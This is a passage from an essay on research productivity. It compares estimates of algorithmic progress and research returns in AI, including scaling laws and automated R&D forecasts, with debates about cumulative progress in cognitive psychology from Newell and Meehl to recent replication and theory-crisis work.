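Algorithmic progress is a better measure for this purpose, because the computing power needed to reach a fixed score can keep falling. Eth and Davidson (2025) collect estimates from several fields in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months in translation, every four months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota. These faster rates come from rougher analyses of shorter periods.

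Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the standard estimate for language models in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to the results of more than 200 language models to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger models and more training text, and counted the rest as algorithmic progress. By this method, training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

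Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this with later figures. A 2025 estimate covering the whole process of building a model, including further training after the main run, is 3.5-fold a year. A similar estimate by Ho from February 2026 is tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also note that matching the performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training in 2026, or 2.5-fold less each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and other researchers estimated algorithmic progress from many benchmarks at once and got rates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

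Part of the disagreement is about what to include. Changes made after the main training run, such as better prompting or letting a model use tools, often improve performance on particular kinds of task as much as a fivefold increase in training would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold one. Eth and Davidson allow for this by choosing a doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year. This is roughly midway between the eight-month estimate and an informal finding that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months. The second figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so the six-month doubling time is only a reasonable guess.

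A more basic weakness is that these estimates count any improvement in performance that computing power does not explain as progress in methods. Economists calculate total factor productivity in much the same way, and there too any error in the measured inputs ends up in the result. Outsiders have had little reliable information about the training of leading models since 2024. If a new model used three times as much computing power as they believe, they will wrongly credit its developers with a threefold improvement in methods.

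### Improvements that work only at scale

A figure such as "threefold a year" also depends on the assumption that better methods save the same proportion of computing power in small training runs as in large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attributing much of the measured progress to a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The most important was the switch from older networks, which processed text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

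Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over ten years, these rates compound to savings of 58-fold and about 9,500-fold. A researcher with a single graphics card would therefore have seen far less progress than a large company, even though both could read the same papers.

The return to research on algorithms can depend on how much computing power is available. As an extreme case, suppose that a model's capability equals its training compute (the computing power used to train it) multiplied by either the quality of its algorithm or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising the algorithm's quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds nothing. The better algorithm becomes useful only with a larger computer, and an observer who sees capability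 jump at that point may credit the computer alone and overlook the earlier research.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence that past progress favoured large models as conclusive. This pattern means that some of the apparent return to research came from research and bigger computers together, and would have been smaller if training runs had stayed the same size. The frontier estimates can still be right as a record of what happened, because training runs did grow and the large companies did get the savings.

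### Dividing progress by effort

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this for four kinds of software and compared the results with those from a more careful statistical method. They measured effort by the number of people who published on each subject. The table gives their results, with the growth of authorship calculated from their other figures.

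| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | r by division | r by the fuller method (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Satisfiability programs | 2 years | 8 years | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

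Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, and their efficiency is measured by how much practice they need. Satisfiability programs have the highest r even though they improved much more slowly than computer vision. Few people joined the field, so each doubling of effort produced more doublings of efficiency.

That result, however, depends heavily on the assumed two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues based it on a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in satisfiability programs, and on the usual rate of Moore's law. If algorithms improved by 10 percent a year, the middle of the range that Grace found in competitions, the same growth in the number of authors would give an r of about 1.1 instead of 4.2.

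For computer vision, the weak point is the count of authors, which includes only people whose papers concern both computer vision and deep learning. Deep learning was a small specialty in 2012, so the count started low and rose quickly. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is young. If a broader count of vision researchers had doubled every three years, for example, r would be 4.

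The intervals in the table allow for chance variation, but they assume that the count of authors and the formula are correct. For each field, they also rest on only one observation of how much efficiency rose over the whole period. Before seeing it, Erdil and colleagues assumed a 90 percent range for r from 0.03 to 37.5. The observation for computer vision narrowed this to between 0.8 and 2.4, but the narrower range is reliable only if the formula describes the field correctly, which one observation can't test.

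Erdil and colleagues had much better data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes by playing huge numbers of games on volunteers' computers. The data cover 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of daily tests by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full formula to 255 observations of efficiency, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

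The two results differ because r concerns cumulative effort, and dividing annual growth rates works only if the field has settled into steady growth. If a new project runs the same number of tests every year, its annual effort does not grow, so dividing the growth rate of progress by that of effort makes r infinite. But its cumulative effort doubles between the first year and the second, and again by the fourth. A young project can therefore progress quickly for a while with almost no growth in annual effort, and dividing the growth rates will overestimate r. If progress is speeding up, the same calculation gives too low a value.

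Stockfish is also one of the few cases with statistical evidence that the measured effort contributed to progress, though the evidence is modest and developers may have run more tests when the program was improving anyway. Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy do not provide even modest evidence of this. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data carry about as much information on their separate effects as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that this measure of research had no effect on productivity.

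This is a serious problem for using r to predict the future. Two quantities that grow exponentially always give a ratio, whether or not one causes the other. There are excellent reasons to think that research causes technological progress, but they come from outside these data and don't establish which researchers to count.

Later writers have tended to omit these reservations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an r of about 1.25 for software in general from the same survey, although the estimates for individual fields range from 0.8 to 3.5. The model does allow its parameters to vary widely around their defaults.

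### An estimate for language models

The calculation of Cunningham and colleagues is a good example of how an estimate for language models works. They take algorithmic progress to be threefold a year, following Ho's estimate of 2024. For effort, they combine the researchers with the computing power used for experiments and weight each by its share of research spending. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They round both to threefold. Because these are yearly multiples, one has to divide their logarithms:

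r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

Each year of research therefore triples efficiency and takes three times the effort of the year before. By this calculation, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, whereas a doubling of effort raised chip density 32-fold.

The next table gives r for other published estimates of progress and other measures of effort. Its columns use the lower staff estimate, Cunningham and colleagues' rounded figure, and the growth in chips.

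| Algorithmic progress per year | r if effort grows 2-fold | r if effort grows 3-fold | r if effort grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process, 2025) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (whole process, 2026) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The highest value in the table is about ten times the lowest, even though the table leaves out broad counts of effort. If we counted everyone in the field and the total grew by only 20 percent a year, threefold annual progress would imply an r of 6. The number of staff at the leading companies is probably a better measure of the effort that improved language models, but those companies started small and hired people who were already doing similar research elsewhere. Their growth therefore overstates the growth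 of effort, as Intel's did in semiconductors, and makes the estimate of r too low.

Spending figures would not settle the matter either, because they combine changes in how much companies buy with changes in the prices they pay. Chips of a given power become cheaper every year while researchers do not, so the usual corrections for inflation do not fit. Companies now also use AI systems in their own research, which is a newer complication. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this use of AI because they do not know its share of spending, which they think was still small. If it had made up 5 percent of effort in a year when it grew 100-fold, r would fall from 1 to about 0.9.

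Eth and Davidson estimate a higher range for r, from 1 to 4. They begin with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and mention a preliminary, unpublished analysis by Epoch AI in which r for language models was at least as high. They also make a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. Half of the algorithm families in one study improved by more than 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of around 4. They admit that the 7 percent figure is a very crude measure of growth in the number of people working on those algorithms.

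They then raise the estimate because training efficiency leaves out two other kinds of progress. Improvements made after training, and methods that let a model run faster, might increase r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that no amount of efficiency would have given the older models might double it again. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements. A one-off gain, such as a trick that makes every model five times as efficient, raises the level of the technology, but it raises r only if similar gains keep arriving at a rate that outpaces the growth in the number of people looking for them.

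Most of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measure effort and from these upward adjustments. The unadjusted figures for training efficiency make an r near 1 plausible, with perhaps a factor of two or three of uncertainty either way. A finite r means that each new gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. But an r near 1 is still higher than the values between 0.14 and 0.4 that Bloom and colleagues found for crop breeding and the American economy as a whole.

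### Scaling laws and the supposed wall

Developers can also improve a language model without any new ideas by training it with more computing power and more text. The returns to doing so follow fairly regular patterns known as scaling laws. Researchers measure a model's error by how badly it predicts the next word in a text, and they find that

error = floor + k ÷ C^a

where C is the computing power used in training and k is a constant. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The exponent a controls how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. It is roughly 0.15 in the law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, which is still the basic model for training of this kind.

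With an exponent of 0.15, ten times the computing power removes about 29 percent of the avoidable error. The table shows the effect of three such increases on a model. For the last column, the model's assumed starting score is 130 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each tenfold increase adds about 15 points, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data.

| Computing power | Avoidable error | Reduction from the previous row | Capabilities index |
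|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 130 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 145 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 175 |

The last increase takes 900 additional units of computing power, a hundred times as many as the first, and achieves half as much, so the return per unit has fallen about 200-fold. These are diminishing returns to computing power. But a scaling law describes models built with the same methods throughout, so it cannot show whether the next improvement in methods will be harder to find than the last.

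Critics have nevertheless treated such curves as evidence that the field is nearing its limits. The title of a 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", became the argument's slogan. El Louadi made a version of the argument in 2025, with a graph of falling error that is in effect a scaling law. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page updated in November 2026, describes scale as the dominant story of AI progress and states that more computing power, electricity and data have consistently led to better performance.

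Both descriptions fit the table, since the reduction in error shrinks from row to row while the index rises by a steady 15 points. Neither column shows a wall, meaning a level of computing power beyond which performance stops responding to more. The index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power over many orders of magnitude, which in Dreyfus's terms is a continuum rather than a discontinuity.

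The critics have a stronger case on cost. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years of that growth would require training runs about 1,800 times as large as today's. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits, and one of them, Basil Halperin, is writing a paper on the danger of "running out of GDP". If training compute only doubled each year, its contribution to the index would fall from about 10 points a year to 4.5, even if the scaling law did not change.

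The same slope gives a rough idea of how much progress depends on computing power. Four- to fivefold annual growth in computing power adds 9 to 10 points to the index, and threefold algorithmic progress adds another 7. The total of 16 to 18 points a year would be somewhat more than the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. The slope may be a little too steep, because models with more computing power are usually newer and also have better methods. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, unless the index misses much of the improvement. Tenfold progress alone would add 15 points a year, which exceeds the measured rise even without any contribution from larger training runs.

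### Ideas, experiments and data

None of the estimates of r can show how much of the progress came from researchers' ideas, because the number of researchers, the computing power available for experiments and the quality of training data all rose together.

Machine learning experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of the models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training. This experimental work very likely affected how quickly the company found better methods.

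Suppose that efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. If computing power then stops growing while the number of researchers continues to double, the same history is consistent with at least three outcomes. Progress continues at threefold a year if only researchers matter, slows in the long run to 1.5-fold a year if researchers and experiments have equal weight, and eventually dies away if only experiments matter.

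Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, the case that matters most in arguments about automated research. They argue that researchers could no longer run more or larger experiments by buying more chips. Researchers would also lose the easy discoveries that came when each new scale of computing let them try previously untestable methods. This fits Gundlach's finding that the most valuable changes helped mainly in large models.

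Both points have replies. When algorithms become more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every year. Developers can also learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But small experiments reveal the least about the methods that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important, because the advantages of those methods appear only at large scale. The size of Eth and Davidson's reduction is a guess, and a careful reader could defend a larger or smaller one.

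Better data is even harder to separate from better ideas. If a developer removes repetitive and badly written pages from a collection of text, a model trained on the remainder may reach the same score with half the computing power. The standard method counts this as a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is this kind of improvement in data. Ho and colleagues had instead interpreted the record in 2024 as showing that most new methods let models learn more from the same data. If so, data is less likely to become scarce.

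Better data can be a product of research or an input that companies buy, and the difference matters for estimating r. A better filter for web pages is a product of research, and its gain comes only once because it can't remove the same bad pages again. Problems and solutions commissioned from paid experts are an input, like chips or salaries, and a company can keep buying more. Hardly any public estimates exist of what AI companies spend on data. If that spending has grown faster than staff and computing power, the usual calculations understate the growth of effort and overstate r.

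In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and experimental computing power to estimate how easily each can replace the other, but the results were inconclusive. The most direct test would be for an AI company to randomly assign different amounts of staff and computing power to its research teams, then compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

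## What counts as progress in cognitive psychology

Researchers who disagree about the returns to machine learning still agree that a model is better if it reaches the same score with less computing power. Cognitive psychologists have no equivalent standard. They study processes that nobody can observe directly, using tasks they invent for the purpose. Each task has its own unit, such as milliseconds of delay or words recalled, and nobody knows how to compare a gain in one unit with a gain in another.

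There are at least five plausible measures of progress, and a field can gain by one while standing still by another.

| Measure | What counts as a gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New phenomena | A regularity in behaviour that nobody had reported | A trivial effect counts as much as an important one |
| Replication | An effect that recurs when others repeat the study | A reliable effect may explain nothing |
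| Variance explained | A theory accounts for more of the differences in behaviour | The result depends on the conditions the experimenter chose |
| Unification | One theory does the work of several | A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit anything |
| Prediction | Correct forecasts of experiments not yet run | A model may forecast well although nobody understands it |

Variance explained depends on the range of conditions the experimenter chooses, although it looks the most like a proper scale because it runs from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose people take 2 milliseconds longer to recognise a shape for every degree of tilt, and everything else that affects their speed adds scatter with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. If the experimenter uses tilts spread evenly from 0 to 60 degrees, tilt explains about 11 percent of the variance. With the same theory and the same people, but tilts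 spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees, it explains about 52 percent.

### The General Problem Solver as a theory of thinking

Cognitive simulation seemed to offer its own measure of progress, the number of a person's steps that a program reproduces. To compare a person with the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon gave a student a logic problem as a puzzle in rearranging symbols. He had twelve rules for changing one string of symbols into another, did not need to know what the symbols meant, and talked aloud as he worked. The program received the same problem and rules, and printed each goal it set and each rule it tried.

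In places the two records matched well. The student thought of using a rule that would let him drop half of the expression, then noticed that he would lose a letter he needed. The program tried the same rule and gave it up for the same reason. But the student's remark covered both halves at once, whereas the program tried one half and then the other. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have considered the halves separately and reported them together. Later, the student went back and corrected a step he had already taken. This mismatch was harder to explain, because the program had no procedure for doing that.

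Dreyfus argued that Newell and Simon could not set these mismatches aside. An established science can tolerate exceptions, he said, because its practitioners already have good reason to believe in its laws, but Newell and Simon still had to prove that human thinking follows a program at all.

He was right that a partial match is weak evidence for so general a claim. It is still a reasonable start for a theory of one kind of problem solving, and a programmer could add a procedure for revising earlier steps. But a programmer who adds a procedure after every mismatch will eventually match any record, so the better fit would mean little unless the revised program also matched new people on new problems. When a student says nothing about a step, it is also unclear whether the student skipped it or just didn't mention it.

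Simon predicted that by 1967 most psychological theories would be programs, or qualitative statements about programs. In its strict form the prediction failed, even among his colleagues. In its looser form it came partly true in cognitive psychology, and hardly at all in fields such as social and clinical psychology. The best evidence comes from Newell, who was sympathetic to Simon's approach and commented in 1972 on the papers at a symposium on visual information processing at Carnegie Mellon, his own university. All the papers treated people as processors of information, so the idea behind the prediction had clearly spread. But most offered at best a flow diagram, and Newell complained that the diagrams left too much open to perform the tasks they described. Only William Chase and Simon's work on chess, together with a related simulation, came close to what he wanted.

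The programme itself continued. Newell and Simon (1976) still held that scientists build programs partly to discover new phenomena and to analyse known ones.

### Twenty questions with nature

Newell's (1973) comments on the symposium papers, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, became a famous criticism of the field. He praised the papers highly but doubted that they would ever combine into a coherent account of the mind. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best. He also listed 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once, whether they learn gradually or in a single jump, and whether they forget because memories decay or because other memories interfere.

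The strategy resembles twenty questions, the game in which a player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. It works only if each answer is final. Newell thought that the answers in psychology were never final, and that the issues became "muddier and muddier" until researchers tired of them.

Newell's example came from a journal that reached him while he was writing. When people hear three items in the left ear and three in the right at the same time, they find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them in pairs. In 1958 Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch attention between ears. Hundreds of papers followed. In 1972 Arthur Wingfield and Dorothy Byrnes proposed that only the time each item waits in memory matters, and Newell was confident that their paper would not settle the question either.

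He traced the trouble partly to the subject matter. The same person can do the same task by different methods, depending on goals, knowledge and small details of the instructions. An experimenter who doesn't know which method was used can't interpret the result, and one who averages over several methods may find a regularity that does not exist. Suppose ten people each learn a response in a single jump, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2, and so on. Their average score rises by 10 percentage points a trial, so learning looks gradual even though each person learned all at once.

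The symposium included a real case, David Klahr's measurement of how long people take to see how many dots are in a small group. His first estimate was 66 milliseconds for each additional dot. The estimate fell to 25 milliseconds when he kept only the responses that one person made without moving their eyes.

The theories also lacked what programmers call a control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin specified the memory stores in their influential model of memory and fitted it to several experiments with numerical precision, but they had to devise a separate procedure for each task. With that freedom, someone can always reopen the argument by proposing another way people might have done the task.

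Researchers carried forward only a verbal summary of each experiment, usually which of two opposing views it supported. This left out the details needed to judge whether two experiments were comparable. A single new result could then challenge one part of a theory without having to fit the rest of the evidence.

### Newell's remedies and the unified architectures

Newell proposed that psychologists build complete models, including the control structure, that perform the experimental task. He favoured production systems, which are sets of rules of the form "if this is in memory, do that".

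Another remedy was to analyse one complex task, such as chess, in many studies, so that the results had to fit together. He cited Donald Dansereau's thesis on mentally multiplying numbers such as 17 and 638. Dansereau's model had about six parameters, including the times for moving numbers in and out of memory. Dansereau measured each parameter in a small separate experiment instead of adjusting it until the model fitted the multiplication times, so the model could fail, and its failure would have been informative.

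The remaining proposal was a single program that would perform many different tasks, taking the instructions for each as a person does. It might sit a standard intelligence test, for example. Newell spent much of his later career on this idea. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that he developed Soar, which he presented as a unified theory of cognition, and worked on it until he died in 1992. In 1973 he had wondered whether psychologists would have found the essential structure of the mind by that year.

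Soar is a production system with a general method of learning. When it has no rule for choosing the next step, it treats the choice as a smaller problem, solves it by searching, and stores the result as a new rule. It does not have to search the next time, so it becomes faster with practice, as people do.

ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, has been used more widely to fit experimental data. By default each rule takes 50 milliseconds to apply, in any task. A memory's strength depends on how often and how recently a person has used it:

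strength = sum of t^(−0.5) over all past uses

Here t is the time since each use. An item studied once, 100 seconds ago, has a strength of 0.1. After 400 seconds the strength has fallen to 0.05, and if nothing else differs, retrieving the item takes twice as long. Studying it twice at about the same time would have doubled the strength and halved the retrieval time. The same exponent governs both forgetting and practice, and modellers have usually kept it at 0.5 in work on word lists, arithmetic and many other tasks.

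This is the kind of unification Newell wanted, and it is the best reply to his pessimism. It is incomplete, though, because the modeller still writes new rules for each task and often adjusts other parameters, such as the one that converts strength into seconds. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler objected in 2000 that a good fit is persuasive only if the theory could not have fitted other plausible results equally well. Fixed parameters limit the results ACT-R can fit, but the modeller's freedom to choose rules weakens that limit, so a good fit is a weaker test than Dansereau's procedure was.

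### Theories that fade away

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, made a harsher complaint about what he called the "soft" areas of psychology, including clinical, social and personality psychology. He wrote that researchers in more developed sciences either add a theory to established knowledge or abandon it because the facts contradict it. In soft psychology, he argued, they became enthusiastic about a theory, explained away inconsistent results and then lost interest.

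Meehl's examples included the "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer of 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that they cast doubt on this claim and that the original question remained unsolved after ten years. Meehl (1990) repeated the general charge but allowed for "certain striking exceptions".

Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, put much of the blame on tests of statistical significance. Such a test checks whether the data are compatible with no difference between two groups. But so many things influence human behaviour that two groups almost always differ a little, regardless of the theory being tested. Whether the test detects the difference then depends mainly on how many people the researcher recruits.

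Suppose two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation for reasons unrelated to a theory, and the theory has only an even chance of correctly predicting which group will score higher. With 20 people in each group, the usual 5 percent test supports the theory about 3 percent of the time. With 2,000 in each group, it does so about 44 percent of the time, and with still larger groups the figure approaches 50 percent. Better research therefore makes a worthless theory more likely to pass. Meehl (1967) pointed out that improvement has the opposite effect in physics, because physicists predict a particular value and a more accurate instrument makes a wrong theory more likely to fail.

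He illustrated the difference with weather forecasts. A theory that correctly predicted some rain in April would impress nobody, but one that correctly predicted which days it would rain and how many inches would fall would deserve attention. Psychologists mostly made predictions of the vague kind. They then counted results for and against, and treated a theory with seven successes and three failures as well supported, even though three genuine failures would count against it more than seven such successes counted in its favor.

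Meehl's list of soft areas does not include cognitive psychology, and his argument only partly applies to it. An experiment that tests only whether two conditions differ has the weakness he described, and many of the either-or questions on Newell's list led to such experiments. But some cognitive theories predict the shape of a curve, which is one of the remedies Meehl recommended. For example, the claim that recognition time rises in a straight line with tilt can fail in many more ways than the claim that tilt makes people slower.

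### The "theory crisis" and its doubters

After several prominent findings failed to replicate in the 2010s, some psychologists argued that the field needed better theories as well as more reliable experiments. In 2019, Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that psychology had a "theory crisis" because many hypotheses follow so loosely from the theories behind them that a failed prediction does not count against the theory. They recommended stating theories as mathematical or computational models so that anyone can work out their predictions. In 2021, Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann added that psychologists often lack both robust phenomena for theories to explain and valid measures of the concepts in those theories.

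Five memory researchers argue that decades of small, separate experiments have produced a consistent body of knowledge about memory, and they reject the idea that the usual methods have failed. Psychologists developed standard tasks, found exceptions, and refined their theories and experiments until they had explained many of the exceptions. Where findings in other areas are inconsistent, researchers may just not have looked hard enough for a hidden condition that explains the differences, or the results may concern different phenomena and need no common theory.

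Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) accept in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* that short-term memory research is among the clearest cases of accumulating knowledge. But they reply that even in this area, a review cited by the defenders begins by calling it unrealistic to expect one theory to explain all the findings.

Both sides can be right because they measure progress differently. Newell thought the phenomena on his list were real and hoped their number would double in ten years. Memory research has succeeded in establishing phenomena, but its record on unification is more modest. Many researchers now think interference explains forgetting in verbal short-term memory, but others still defend decay, fifty years after Newell put the question on his list.

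### Mapping a space of experiments

Almaatouq and colleagues argue that Newell's problem persists across the social and behavioural sciences, and propose a different way of designing experiments. Their main example is whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone. A century of experiments has produced conflicting results, but the studies differ in task, group size, incentives and much else. Nobody recorded these differences in a common form, so reviewers can't determine which of them caused the conflict.

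In an integrative experiment, researchers first list every feature of an experiment that might affect its result. Each feature becomes one dimension of a "design space", and each possible experiment is a point in that space. The researchers run experiments at many points, fit a model to the results, and test the model by predicting the outcome at points they have not yet tried.

The obvious obstacle is the number of possible experiments. If each feature is either present or absent, 8 features give 256 experiments, 20 give about a million and 30 give about a billion. Lighthill saw the same combinatorial explosion in AI. Researchers can reduce the work by running a few experiments, fitting a rough model to the results and then running the experiments they expect to learn most from. This helps only if the results of some experiments help predict the results of others. Almaatouq and colleagues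 concede that in some fields they may not, and think finding that out would be useful.

Three existing studies come close to the method. One re-examined a claim that a cue shown too briefly and masked too well for people to notice could make them favour speed over accuracy. The study varied 16 features at random across nearly 5,000 miniature experiments, and found the effect only where people could see the cue. This is much better evidence than one failed replication, because an unlucky choice of colour or timing can't explain the result.

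Another study collected choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. According to prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. The study found both tendencies, but their strength varied with the kind of gamble. A model that accounted for this variation predicted choices better. The remaining study gathered 40 million moral judgements about self-driving cars. Other researchers used these data to build a theory with more than 100 predictors, so it predicts well but is hard to understand.

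Almaatouq and colleagues say that large integrative studies are at least ten times as cost-effective as the usual method. They estimate that a typical paper costs about 100,000 dollars in labour and 1,000 in data collection, and that one large integrative study would cost about 2 million. A conventional programme of 100 papers, the number their data costs imply, would cost about 10 million, or five times as much as the large study. The programme would need about 200 papers to cost ten times as much. All these figures are rough guesses, and the comparison assumes that the large study would yield as much knowledge as the separate papers did.

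Some critics think a better method already exists. In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues recommend an approach that Egon Brunswik introduced about seventy years ago. Experimenters using it sample situations from the environment they want their conclusions to apply to. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that few psychologists adopted it, partly because nobody could say how to define and sample the full range of situations.

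Other critics doubt that anyone can draw the map. Two laboratories may both record "social perceptiveness" but mean different things by it, so their experiments only appear comparable. The list of features may also omit the one that matters. The memory researchers object that physicists would hardly have found Newton's laws by varying the shape, texture and speed of objects all at once, since they made progress by removing such disturbances. This objection is most convincing where behaviour has a few strong causes that can be isolated. If behaviour depends on dozens of causes that alter one another's effects, removing the disturbances may also remove what the psychologist wanted to explain.

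### Failing to accumulate and diminishing returns

Neither Newell nor Meehl claimed that psychology has diminishing returns, though both are easy to cite in support of that view. Newell said that psychologists had never been so successful in their experiments, and that half of him was delighted by how far they had come in ten years. He worried that the results would not combine, however many there were. Work in AI, by contrast, seemed to him to accumulate, because new programs kept appearing that did everything earlier ones did and more.

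In the formula for research returns, the constant θ sets the scale of progress. Misdirected effort means a low θ, while problems that get harder mean a β above 0. If a field has a low θ and a β of 0, its progress is poor but doesn't get worse, and better methods would speed it up without more researchers.

Meehl blamed slow progress on the subject as well as the methods. He listed twenty features that make human psychology hard to study, such as the number of variables and the influence of chance on a person's life. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2021) says he attributed slow progress "only partly" to these features. Because they made the subject as hard to study in 1940 as in 1978, they are a reason to expect slow progress throughout, and so they also belong in θ.

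A field whose findings fail to accumulate can still look as if it has diminishing returns. The first studies of a new theory seem to support it, and later ones find exceptions. If the early support came from weak tests, progress appears to stop even though the early gains were never real. Research on the risky shift followed this pattern within a decade.

The choice of measure can also make returns appear to diminish, as in the example of the recipes. Newell imagined that psychologists would find another hundred phenomena in thirty years. If these were added to his 59 at a steady rate, the total would grow by 5.6 percent a year at the start and 2.1 percent at the end. The additions would look like no progress to anyone who, like Newell, was waiting for the phenomena to fit together.

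## Whether cognitive psychology now gets less for its effort

Psychology has no standard estimate of research productivity. Bloom and colleagues calculated it for chips, crops, medicine and whole companies, but not for psychology. An estimate would require a unit of progress, which psychologists lack, and a count of researchers. Researchers have partial measures, such as the size of studies, how often results replicate, how papers cite one another, and how well theories predict people's choices.

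### The effort behind a paper

The number of psychologists is only a rough measure of effort in cognitive psychology. According to the American government's annual survey of new doctorates, the number awarded in psychology each year roughly doubled between 1970 and 2000. But many of these graduates went on to treat patients, and cognitive psychologists are a minority of those who do research.

Counts of papers are not much better. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) assembles the largest collection of recent results in psychology, drawn from about 373,000 empirical articles published between 2004 and 2024, or some 18,000 a year. The articles come from only five publishers, so the collection is more useful as a sample of results than as a measure of the field's growth. It leaves out the American Psychological Association, whose Journal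 of Experimental Psychology published much of the classic work on memory and attention.

Sample sizes show a clearer trend. For *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* (2023), Böschen used software to extract statistics from 57,909 articles in 12 journals. The median sample was about 105 people in articles published up to 2015 and 190 in later ones. The increase varied by subfield, according to Bogdan's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, published by the Association for Psychological Science. In social psychology, the median stayed at around 80 to 100 until 2014 and has since risen to about 250. In cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology, samples are 50 to 100 percent larger than a decade ago.

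Larger samples do not always make research much more expensive. Almaatouq and colleagues roughly estimate that data collection makes up only about 1 percent of a typical paper's cost, so doubling the number of participants would barely raise the total. That may be about right for a short online questionnaire, but laboratory work on memory costs more. Bogdan, a memory researcher, explains that recall depends partly on chance, so each participant has to complete many trials. Participants may also have to return on another day, because an immediate test would be too easy.

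### How often results recur

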